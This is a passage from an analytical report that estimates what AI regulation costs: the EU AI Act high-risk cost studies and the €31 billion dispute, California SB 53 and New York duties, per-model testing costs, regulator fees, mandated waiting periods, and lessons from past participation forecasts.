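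When Epoch searched for large models, it looked hardest at companies known to have enough hardware, including four of the five above as well as Microsoft, NVIDIA and ByteDance. Adding those three would raise the count to eight, but all three may still be below the states' threshold, because the largest NVIDIA and ByteDance models on Epoch's list used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Microsoft had no models on it.

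The weakest step is the division by 2.75, because that ratio comes from a lower threshold and an earlier year. If developers average four models each above 10²⁶, the 24 models belong to six companies, and if they average 1.5, the models belong to 16.

The ratio of models to developers should also rise over time, because the model totals are cumulative and the same companies keep releasing new models. Dividing the 2028 median of 81 models by 2.75 gives 29 developers, which would require about 20 more companies to pay for training runs this large. If there were still only nine developers, they would have trained an average of nine such models each. For any date more than a year or so ahead, it is safer to list the companies that could afford a large enough run and estimate the probability that each will do one.

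A regulator needs both counts because some duties apply to each developer and others to each new model. Seven large developers would send New York 28 quarterly risk summaries a year, however many models they release. The number of model reports rises in proportion to releases, and the medians for 2026 and 2027 imply about 23 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP worldwide during 2027.

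## How one EU AI Act study produced rival cost totals

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems depend on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. That makes the covered systems harder to count than those above a compute threshold. In July 2021 an American think tank said these rules would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It took its inputs from a study for the European Commission, but the study's tables give €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion for the same years. Most of the gap comes from the assumed share of AI that the rules would cover.

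None of these figures is an estimate for a frontier developer, because the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

### The cost of one system

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the AI Act's costs while the Commission was preparing its proposal. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They started with an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and called that amount of AI a "unit", so a system that costs €340,000 counts as two units.

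They then listed what a company would have to do to meet the proposed requirements, such as documenting its training data and testing the system's accuracy, and estimated 343 hours of work per unit. At €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, the work comes to €10,977. Extra data (€500), security tests (€5,000) and a fifth of an employee's time (€12,800) bring the total to €29,277 a year. This is 17.2% of €170,000, the source of the often-quoted 17%.

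Several of these inputs may be too low. Most experts at a workshop told the team that €32 an hour was not a realistic wage for AI specialists. Doubling it, for both the listed hours and the part-time employee, raises the cost per unit to about €53,000, or 31% of the unit's value. Renda and colleagues also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, as well as most of the one-time work of adapting to a new law, which they thought "almost futile" to estimate before the rules were clear. American companies' experience with section 404 suggests that this one-time work could be expensive. Although the €29,277 is an annual cost, the team multiplied it only by the units developed in each year, so a hiring tool sold in 2023 and still in use in 2025 adds nothing to their 2025 total.

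The 17% estimate is also based on the assumption that compliance costs rise in proportion to a system's value. Intellera (2022) questioned this using the example of an AI provider with €23.2 million in revenue. According to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the company would pay about €4 million if its costs followed the value of the AI market, but only €301,200 by another method. The proportional rule may still give a reasonable total for the whole economy if errors on cheap and expensive systems offset each other, but it isn't a sound way to estimate a single company's costs.

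### From 17% to €31 billion

Renda and colleagues needed five steps to get from the AI market to a total for 2025.

1. **Forecast AI spending.** They took 22% of a market research firm's global forecast as the EU's share, which gave €66.3 billion for 2025. An older forecast from another firm gave €31.7 billion.
2. **Apply the 17.2%.** On the higher forecast, compliance would cost €11.4 billion if the rules covered all AI.
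3. **Deduct the baseline.** They assumed that companies' existing practices and growing experience would save 36% of the cost by 2025, which leaves €7.3 billion.
4. **Keep only the high-risk share.** They assumed that 10% of AI was high-risk, which leaves €726 million.
5. **Add certification.** An outside body would have to check each high-risk system. At an average of €18,660 per unit, this adds €727 million and brings the total to €1.45 billion.

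The €31 billion estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry think tank ITIF. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. Adding up the results of step 2 for 2021 to 2025 gives €31.3 billion, so the Center appears to have stopped at that step. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) adds that the estimate excludes harder-to-measure losses, such as investors avoiding European start-ups.

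The Center had some reason to use the higher market forecast, because Renda and colleagues thought it more likely. It had less reason to include 2021, which accounts for €2.7 billion of the five-year total, because the researchers expected the law to take effect in 2022.

The study's loose wording may have encouraged the mistake. Its conclusion puts compliance costs at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost" and does not mention the 10% coverage until the next sentence.

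### The argument over coverage and the baseline

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to the total for two main reasons. The Center had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. It had also ignored the work that companies already did. A Commission official raised the same two points with Tech Monitor.

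Mueller replied that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. CEPS pointed out that in education it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not everything else a school might do with AI. Mueller was right that the 10% had little evidence behind it, and the study describes the true share as unknown. But even a 35% share wouldn't support a total of €31 billion, which requires the rules to cover 100%.

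The share could also be too low because of how the proposal defined AI. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the definition was broad enough to cover a wide range of ordinary software. If so, the market forecasts left out some of the products that the law would regulate, and 10% of those forecasts would be too small a base.

On the baseline, the Commission official argued that companies had to make their systems robust and accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller asked why Europe then needed the law. The official answered that protecting safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both arguments have some merit, because some companies do this work without a law and others don't. But a forecaster who leaves such work out of a law's costs also has to leave the harm that work prevents out of the law's benefits.

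The study's baseline deduction has another weakness. Renda and colleagues had no survey of what companies were doing, so they used an index of how intensively each sector worked with data and assumed that the best-prepared sector would avoid half the cost. This gave a saving of 9% in 2020. They then raised it to 36% by 2025, partly because companies would become familiar with their new obligations. That familiarity may make compliance cheaper, but companies wouldn't have gained it without the law. If the saving had stayed at 9%, step 4 would have given just over €1 billion for 2025 instead of €726 million.

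Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, reviewed both estimates but had worked on neither. They called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist" but also criticized the Commission's analysis. They point out that the support study is separate from the Commission's official impact assessment, which took most of its financial figures from the study but left out some categories of cost. Someone who cites the study as the Commission's estimate may therefore be quoting a figure that the Commission chose not to use.

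### Recomputing the total

The table below uses the study's higher market forecast and varies the other assumptions. The 35% rows use Mueller's figure, a share of the economy, as the share of AI that is high-risk, which is probably too high.

| Share of AI covered | Baseline deducted | Certification added | 2025 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | €11.4 billion | €31.3 billion |
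| 35% | No | No | €4.0 billion | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | Yes | Yes | €5.1 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 10% | No | No | €1.1 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | No | €0.7 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Yes | €1.5 billion | €4.4 billion |

Changing the share from 100% to 10% divides the total by ten. For 2025, deducting the baseline divides it by only 1.6, and adding certification then roughly doubles the result. Switching to the lower market forecast would halve every figure for that year. The disagreement over the share therefore explains much of the gap between the two sides' totals.

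The lower total, a headline €1.5 billion, is also uncertain. With the Commission's own range of 5% to 15% for the high-risk share, the 2025 total could be anywhere between €0.7 billion and €2.2 billion, after deducting the baseline and adding certification.

### The €400,000 quality management system

The Center also warned that a small or mid-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Most of this would go toward the quality management system that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products.

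The figure comes from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips whom Renda and colleagues interviewed about medical devices. For a company with 100 employees, building a system from scratch and getting one product approved would cost €193,000 to €330,050, and running the system would cost another €71,400 a year. CEPS complained that the Center had probably added the two upper figures. But the study also adds them, giving a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450.

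The Center's real error was applying the top of that range to a smaller company, one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For 50 employees, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000. The Center also said the €400,000 would take about 40% of such a company's profits, which implies a profit of €1 million. The yearly €71,400 would take about 7% of that profit.

How much the system adds to a company's costs depends on whether the company already has one. The Commission official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies did and so would pay nothing extra. But the study estimates that a company with an existing system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and get one product approved. After that, the new yearly cost might be only the €9,000 audit, because the study treats the other €62,400 as existing spending.

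ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* reports Mueller's claim that the Center's figure included the cost of a quality management system. That is true of the €400,000 figure, but the €31 billion total can be reproduced without one. The study's own totals also exclude it, because Renda and colleagues assumed that every company would seek approval by having an outside body test the product itself. Experts told them that these bodies seldom tested software this way, and the team doubted that it was feasible for AI. Every thousand companies that had to build and run a quality management system instead would add €264 million to €401 million in the first year, minus what they saved on product tests.

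### Newer estimates and old figures

In 2026, Europeans were still using cost estimates from 2021 to argue about the AI Act. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, wrote *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* in March. The headline uses the Center's total, but the article puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to add up to €31 billion. The article also repeats the 40% loss of profits for a company with 50 workers, without mentioning turnover or the assumption that the company has no quality management system.

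Bonefeld-Dahl also repeats the Center's claim that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20%. If high-risk systems account for 10% of AI investment and investment in those systems falls by 20%, total AI investment falls by only 2%.

The €29,277 figure is also still in use. The summary of a Korean news article, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives the cost as about €29,300 per system a year but omits that this was for a system worth €170,000.

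Industry groups have added a higher figure. In a joint statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), they say that the Commission's own analysis puts the cost to a small or mid-sized company at up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 in each later year. The first number matches the study's upper figure for a company with 50 employees, but the second is more than twice the study's €71,400. The groups then raise the initial cost to €600,000, citing "further studies". Bonefeld-Dahl gives the same figure and cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so the "initial" cost seems to include €300,000 that the company would pay every year.

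A more recent, lower estimate from the Commission puts extra costs at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for high-risk AI that already falls under product-safety and quality rules, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Other systems would cost more. For products already under those rules, the 2021 study's figures come to about €46,000 with certification, or €35,000 after the baseline deduction. The two estimates are reasonably close, but both are forecasts and the newer one may draw on the older, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is accurate.

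### What anyone can check so far

AI spending in 2025 is the only input to the study that can already be compared with an outcome, and even that comparison is difficult. OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains that published totals mix actual spending with pledges and multi-year plans, and that some cover only research while others include military AI. In September 2025, the OECD and the Commission released a common method for measuring AI investment in the EU. Comparing the study's €66.3 billion with a total that uses another definition could make the study's figure look too high or too low.

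Nobody can yet measure what share of AI systems are high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still listed guidelines on classifying high-risk systems as future work. The proposed Act required providers to register these systems in an EU database, which would supply a count once the duties apply. Calculating the share would also require an estimate of the total number of AI systems.

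The evidence on unit costs consists mostly of companies' own accounts. A German AI Association position paper (KIBV, 2026) quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that had put "enormous resources" into staff and consultants. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups in 15 sessions and held a workshop with 15 participants. They heard about high compliance costs, but also about companies avoiding high-risk products or deliberately not complying. Such interviews suggest that the number of high-risk systems will depend partly on how companies respond to the rules, but they can't supply an average cost per system.

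Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that had developed an AI camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night, but dropped the project after looking at the Act's requirements. The company lost a useful product but spent nothing more on compliance. Dropped projects like this make a law look cheaper in any later count of compliance costs.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but national authorities and technical standards weren't ready in time, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. In its proposal to amend the Act, available on the parliamentary document site IPEX, the Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs. Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026. Duties for standalone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027,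 according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028.

The duties therefore did not apply in any of the years covered by the 2021 forecasts. Companies have spent money on preparation, but nobody has observed the compliance costs that either side forecast. The Center's €10.9 billion and the study's €1.45 billion for 2025 were both wrong about the date, but that error doesn't show which was closer on the cost per system or the share covered.

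The delay also means that a forecaster can't just move the old total to a new year, because the market may have grown by then. In the higher market forecast, the market grew by 44% a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the first full year for standalone systems, the study's €726 million would become about €2.2 billion, even with the same cost per unit, baseline and high-risk share. This is only an illustration, since extending a 2020 market forecast that far would be reckless.

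Better standards could lower the cost by saving companies from guessing what the law requires. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission also proposed extending the simplified quality-management duties from the very smallest companies to small and medium-sized ones. That would reduce the cost for the kind of company in the Center's example. Otherwise, the delay left much of the law's substance unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time.

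The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029. By then, standalone systems will have been under the rules for one to two years, and AI in regulated products for less. Much of the recorded spending will be start-up costs, and what companies spent on preparations before December 2027 will be missing unless someone asks them about it.

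## Costing evaluation and transparency duties for each developer

A frontier AI law gives each developer several different jobs, and each job needs its own estimate. Some come round every year, others come with every new model, and some laws add a fee:

**yearly cost per developer = yearly tasks + (new models × cost per model) + fees**

Waiting for test results or permission costs the company time instead of money, so it needs a separate estimate.

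### The tasks in California's law

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the final version of SB 53 in enough detail to serve as a checklist. The table adds two duties that other states impose.

| Task for a large developer | How often | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework covering ten topics | Review yearly; publish and justify any major change within 30 days | Following the framework, more than writing it |
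| Report on each new model | Before or at release, and again after a substantial modification | Number of releases |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Whether the company already assesses these risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Staff who can recognize an incident |
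| Anonymous channel for employees' warnings | Permanent, with monthly updates to whoever reported | Investigating what employees report |
| Outside audit (Illinois) | Yearly from 2028 | Auditors' daily rates and the scope of the audit |
| Fee (New York) | The state divides its office's running costs among large developers | The office's budget and the number of payers |

California's law requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then follow that description, but it doesn't prescribe any tests. A company that promises more tests therefore commits itself to higher costs. The EU's AI Act requires testing for the largest models. A forecaster should count all the required testing as a gross cost of the EU's rules, but for California should count only the testing that developers are likely to promise.

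Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have much less to write. Their report on a new model needs only seven basic items, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Someone who knows the product could probably write that in a day, though the company still has to report incidents.

### The Future Society's estimate

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate what such duties would cost for one general-purpose model. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published it while EU negotiators were deciding whether to regulate these models at all. The analysis used Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal and the strictest text then under discussion, and concluded that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model.

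| Per model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

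For internal tests, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on €424,906 who attack the model to find its weaknesses. The researchers' salary was the highest it found in a job advertisement from Anthropic. It also assumed that the tests would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute.

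The Future Society assumed that an outside evaluation would take one month for most models and three months at 10²⁶ FLOP. Each month would need ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, plus one and a half of the developer's own staff in support. The evaluator would also charge €30,000 for other expenses. The Future Society expected 10% of the smallest models to fail the first evaluation and need a second, rising to 90% of the largest. Multiplying out these assumptions reproduces its published figures.

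The Future Society took the €360,000 for documents and quality management from the EU's 2021 cost work on high-risk systems. Most of this is €330,000 for a quality management system, which matches the 2021 study's upper figure for a company with 100 employees. Counting a new quality management system for every model overstates the cost to a developer that releases several, because the models can share one. But The Future Society left out the yearly cost of running the system.

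The Future Society calls its estimate an "upper bound" and assumed high salaries, but it left out several large costs. It counted salaries for internal testing but not the computing power to run the tests. It assumed that nine out of ten of the largest models would fail their first evaluation but didn't include the cost of fixing them. It also included nothing for the appropriate cybersecurity that Article 28b required.

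The Future Society used these results to recommend stronger binding requirements than the negotiators were considering, "with great confidence" that they wouldn't hinder innovation. The estimate can't support that much confidence. The EU also replaced Article 28b before adopting the Act, so the figures are for duties that never became law. Still, The Future Society showed how it calculated its estimate, which makes it more useful than most estimates from companies and campaigners.

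### The share at today's training costs

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the training hardware in each model's investment, arguing that raising this capital is the real obstacle for a developer. But a developer can use the same chips for other models. If the hardware lasts four years and one training run occupies it for three months, the run uses a sixteenth of the hardware's life. Counting only that share cuts the investment in a 10²⁶ model from €1,993 million to about €171 million, and the cost of the same compliance work rises from 0.07% to 0.8% of the investment.

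Training runs have also grown. Under The Future Society's method, a model trained with as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need an investment of €9.8 billion, and compliance would cost about 0.02% of that. The investment estimate is probably too high, because newer chips do more computation per dollar than the ones priced in 2023.

A simpler approach is to try several plausible training costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) quotes supporters of SB 53 as writing that the companies the bill covers spend "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" to train their most advanced models. The Future Society's €1.4 million is about $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used. The last column below multiplies the dollar figure by ten to allow for the missing items.

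| Cost of training the model | Share at $1.5 million | Share at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| $5 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Cost forecasts for these duties could be too low by a factor of ten, since the first forecast for section 404 was too low by more than that on some comparisons. Even then, the direct cost of testing and documentation is unlikely to stop a developer that can afford a billion-dollar training run.

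However, a low cost relative to investment is weak evidence that a rule is worth having. Any fixed cost is negligible next to a large enough training budget, but a useless $1 million report wastes the same amount whatever the budget. In The Future Society's estimates, compliance cost rises by 72% as training compute increases from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, while its share of investment falls by 95%.

### Staff, computing power and time for tests

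A forecaster pricing tests today should add the computing power that The Future Society left out:

**test cost per model = staff + (tasks × attempts × versions × compute cost per attempt) + outside testers**

Suppose a developer tests a model ten times on each of 300 tasks, at $20 in computing power per attempt. One round costs $60,000, and testing five versions of the model before release costs $300,000. If the tasks instead take an AI agent many hours and cost $200 per attempt, testing all five versions costs $3 million, twice The Future Society's total estimate for a 10²⁶ model. These prices are invented to illustrate how much the cost depends on the length of the tasks. A multiple-choice test of biology knowledge costs very little to run, while a test of whether an agent can break into a simulated company network may need thousands of long attempts.

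Developers publish much more about the results of their tests than about what the tests cost. A regulator could improve the evidence by asking each developer how much staff time it spent testing its last release, how large the computing bill was and how many days the testing added before launch. Without these figures, a forecaster has to rely on interviews and should give a range for the computing bill whose upper end is at least ten times its lower end.

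AI can reduce the staff time by writing test questions, running and grading attempts, and drafting the report. In The Future Society's estimate for a 10²⁶ model, internal tests make up 46% of the cost, outside evaluation 29% and documents 25%. If automation halved the cost of internal tests and documents but left outside evaluation unchanged, the total would fall by about 35% and outside evaluation would become the largest item.

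The real saving could easily be smaller. Automated tests use more computing power, and a developer that can test cheaply may test more often. Someone still has to check the grading, particularly if the grader is a similar model that might miss the same faults. A lawyer will also want to read a public statement that could bring a penalty of up to $1 million if false. Some tests, such as experiments on whether a chatbot helps beginners with laboratory work, can't be fully automated because they need people.

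Automation also lowers the baseline, which is what a developer would spend without the law. If automation cuts the cost of a developer's voluntary tests from $2 million to $1 million, the developer saves that money with or without the law. The forecaster should apply the saving to estimates of spending both with and without the law, and not count all of it as a reduction in compliance costs.

Outside auditors may stay expensive for a while because there are few of them. In July 2025 California's legislators planned to require yearly audits under SB 53 from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Illinois's audits start two years earlier, in 2028. If several large developers need an audit in the same year and few firms can do one, $3,000 a day may be too low.

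### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that reporting alone would take 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report, roughly two weeks of one person's time. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for a lawyer, the whole industry would have spent about $503,000 a year.

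The trade groups called this estimate far too low, and whether they were right depends on how much of the information companies already had in one place. One employee who already had the answers could fill in a survey in 83 hours. If ten people from different teams each had to spend two days finding records and checking the text, it would take 160 hours. Companies would also have had 30 days to answer any follow-up questions, and a difficult one could take longer to answer than the survey.

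Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, gave a much higher estimate. Wan told the trade publication PYMNTS that reporting could cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At a lawyer's wage, that would pay for 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, more than the Bureau expected from all the companies combined. Pundi X isn't a frontier developer, so Wan had no special knowledge of how long the work would take.

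Hours recorded under the rule could settle the argument, but there will be none, because President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final version. The best substitute is the time spent on California's quarterly risk summaries. Large developers have been preparing these this year and could say how long each one takes.

### State budgets and fees

A state's own spending becomes a cost to developers only if the state charges them for it. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August 2025 that California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million in each later year, to pay for outside consultants and eight staff. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the same bill proposed, but that spending does not belong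 in an estimate of what the safety rules cost.

The Justice Department's estimate of $2 million a year went out of date within weeks. In September legislators moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, told the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and dropped the audits, whose summaries the Justice Department would have received. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses described the new version of the bill but repeated the August figures and gave no estimate for either office that had gained work.

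California's estimate is still a useful starting point for New York's levy. If New York's oversight office also cost $2 million a year, seven large developers would pay about $286,000 each. With five developers the fee would be $400,000, and with twelve it would be about $167,000. New York's office may well cost more, because it has to register developers as well as review what they send.

A stronger regulator would cost much more. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) examined a proposed ballot initiative for a California AI Safety Commission, which would certify frontier companies' protection plans each year and could sometimes delay increases in their systems' capabilities. The office, which advises California's legislature on spending, expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected fees and penalties on the companies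 to generally cover that cost. If seven companies covered a cost of $30 million a year, they would pay an average of $4.3 million each. The yearly charge could reach 0.5% of a company's California revenue, so a company with $2 billion in revenue there could owe $10 million.

Legislators can also remove fees while drafting a bill. An earlier version of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division with the power to charge developers fees. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records that amendments removed both the division and its fees, and brought the first yearly audits forward from 2028 to 2026. Developers would therefore have had to start paying auditors two years sooner.

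The public argument over SB 1047 was mostly about who could afford it and who might leave California. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. A company that can spend that much on training can probably afford the duties, but that doesn't tell us how much they cost.

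Encina Advisors (2024) warned that companies might move to other states. Its analysis, on the website of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described an "AI-related" industry with 3,496 establishments, $24 billion in wages and $1.86 billion in state income tax. The industry code it used covers research in engineering and the physical sciences generally, and very few of those establishments could have trained a $100 million model. The figures measure the industry's size and don't estimate how much of it would move.

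### Leading developers and newcomers

Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This is largely right for the leading developers, and California, like New York, accepts a system card as the report on a new model. But a company that has never written a framework or tested for these risks has to start from nothing.

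The difference can be large, as a hypothetical law illustrates. It requires a developer to publish a framework, test every new model, protect its models from theft, report quarterly, have a yearly outside audit and pay a fee. The developer in this example releases two models a year. Encina Advisors put average pay in its "AI-related" industry at $215,968, so a year of one employee's time might cost $300,000 with benefits and overheads.

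| Duty | Full cost | Added for a leading developer | Added for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: two staff for a year | $600,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Tests: $1 million per model | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Security | $5,000,000 | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Reports: one person for a year | $300,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Outside audit | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
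| Fee | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $8,700,000 | $1,550,000 | $5,700,000 |

The estimate for each test combines about $700,000 for staff, which is The Future Society's figure for a 10²⁶ model, with $300,000 for computing power. The audit estimate combines 100 expert-days at $3,000 a day with $200,000 for the developer's own time. The security figure and the shares that each company would have spent anyway are guesses. Security is the figure to investigate first because it is the largest and least certain. A newcomer also has a commercial reason to protect an expensive model, so not all of its security spending should be attributed to the law.

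For the leading developer, the audit and the fee make up more than half of the added cost, because it was already carrying out the other duties in some form. Removing the audit would cut its added cost by about a third but the newcomer's by only 9%. Legislators would help new companies more by phasing in the security and testing duties than by removing the audit.

Using voluntary work as the baseline can also understate the law's cost. Companies may have begun some of this work because they expected regulation, in which case part of the cost belongs to the law even though they spent the money before it passed. Outsiders cannot measure that share. A forecaster can report both the full cost and the added cost and explain the difference.

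### The cost of waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The main burden on the developer would be the delay to its next model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year and that the wait delays its release by its full length. The company would forgo $164 million in revenue during a 60-day wait and $247 million during a 90-day wait. All the duties in the invented law together cost $8.7 million a year, slightly more than three days of that revenue.

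The company's actual loss may be much smaller. It avoids the cost of running the new model during the wait. If that cost would have taken half the revenue, a 60-day wait reduces profit by $82 million, not $164 million. The sales may also be delayed rather than lost. If the model still stays on the market for a year, the company receives the same $1 billion later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that revenue is worth about $16 million less after a 60-day delay and $23 million less after a 90-day delay. The loss is closer to the original figures if a rival wins the customers during the wait, or if the model's successor arrives on schedule and shortens its time on the market.

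Lost revenue is an even worse measure of what society loses. If customers go to a rival, the rival gains most of what the first company loses. If every developer has to wait, customers keep using older models and lose the extra benefit the new model would have brought during the delay. That benefit could be worth more than the revenue, because people often value a product at more than its price, and people can die if a medical discovery comes 90 days late. But testers may also find a dangerous fault during the delay. A forecaster should list the company's loss, the public's loss and the expected safety benefit separately.

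The testing schedule matters far more than the testers' salaries, because testing can cause long delays even if the law sets no waiting period. Article 28b required developers to comply before putting a model on the market. The Future Society's assumptions for a 10²⁶ model imply 5.3 months of internal tests and, allowing for failures, an average of 5.7 months of outside evaluation. If a developer did all of this in sequence after training, the release would be 11 months late. For a model earning $1 billion a year, that would postpone over $900 million of revenue, compared with the $1.5 million that The Future Society counted. A sensible developer would test earlier versions during training and run the internal and outside tests at the same time, which might remove most of the delay.

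The delay a rule adds also depends on what the developer already does. If a developer already spends 45 days testing a model before using it to build the next one, a mandatory 60-day wait adds only 15 days, provided the tests can run during the wait.

Delaying every generation of models has a larger effect than delaying a single release. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days, but must wait 90 days before using each one to help build the next. If work on the next model can't start without the new one, each generation takes 270 days, and the developer completes four generations in three years instead of six. The gap would be smaller if some work could proceed without the new model, so a forecaster needs to estimate how much of each model's development depends on the previous one.

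## Forecasting who will comply or sign up

To calculate a total cost from the cost for one developer, a forecaster has to estimate how many developers will comply. Officials often assume all of them will, as California's privacy economists did. Outcomes in other fields suggest this assumption is safest for a few large, visible companies, and for duties that outsiders can check.

### Two schemes that fewer people joined than expected

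The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 created exchanges where people without employer insurance could buy coverage, often with a subsidy. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, forecast that nearly 25 million people would be insured through the exchanges in 2020. Enrolment has been more than 11 million below the original forecast every year since 2016, according to American Action Forum's *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance* (2021). Enrolment in 2020 was therefore below 14 million, so the forecast was at least 75% too high.

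The error was smaller at first. *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) found that the CBO had overestimated exchange enrolment by 30%, and would have come within 18% if it had correctly predicted incomes and health care prices in 2014. Wrong economic inputs explain about two-fifths of that early error. Much of the rest came from people's decisions. *Downgrading the Affordable Care Act* (Blase, 2015) reports that the 2010 forecasts erred most on people who would get no subsidy. Enrolment was far below the forecast even while the law fined most people who went without insurance. Congress cut that fine to zero from 2019.

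The CBO made the opposite mistake with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, underestimating enrolment by about 14%. Medicaid costs most of its members little or nothing. A forecaster who applied one participation rate to the whole law would have missed this difference. The CBO still did better than many other prominent forecasters, so its errors were probably due more to the difficulty of the task than to poor forecasting by the office.

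Britain's Green Deal, launched in 2013, let households borrow money to pay for insulation and other energy-saving work. Ministers had spoken of reaching 14 million homes by 2020. Only 14,000 households took up the offer, according to Scottish Housing News' *Green Deal cost £17,000 per household, finds watchdog*. The government spent £240 million on the scheme, or about £17,000 per participating household. The National Audit Office's *Green Deal and Energy Company Obligation* concludes that the scheme's design did not persuade householders that the work was worth paying for.

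The 14 million figure was more an ambition than a forecast. Brecknell (2016) reports in *NAO*, a Civil Service World article, that the scheme lacked targets and that officials had not tested it or made full use of the evidence. Without yearly targets, officials had no agreed number below which they would conclude that the scheme was failing.

A company can't turn down a mandatory rule the way a householder can turn down a loan, but it may be unaware of the rule, decide that the rule doesn't apply, or ignore it.

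### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias if they use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. They must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audit results and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

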